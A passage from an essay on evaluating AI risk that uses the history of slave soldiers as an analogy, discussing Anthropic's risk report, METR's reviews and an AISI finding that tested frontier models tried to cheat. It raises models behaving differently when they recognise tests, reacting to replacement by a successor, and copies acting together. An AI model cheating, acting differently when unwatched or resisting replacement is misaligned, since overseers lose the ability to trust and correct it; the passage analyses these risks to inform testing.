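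Tests can also be reassuring only because the models cannot yet do much damage. A first-year recruit under the Samanids was harmless mainly because he was on foot. Anthropic's argument about badly aligned models begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", though Anthropic admits in its risk report that this could be wrong. Because the argument rests partly on what models cannot do, it does not show how they would behave once they became more capable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. But its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models' abilities.

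Those limits are changing and are hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

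An AI system's conduct might also change as it gains power, and Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The history of slave soldiers cannot show whether this will happen, but it suggests situations to test. Developers could examine how a model behaves when a new owner takes charge, when it learns that a successor will replace it, or when many copies could act together. These tests would be more informative than watching it obey a secure master, though a model that recognised them as tests might still behave differently when it held real power.
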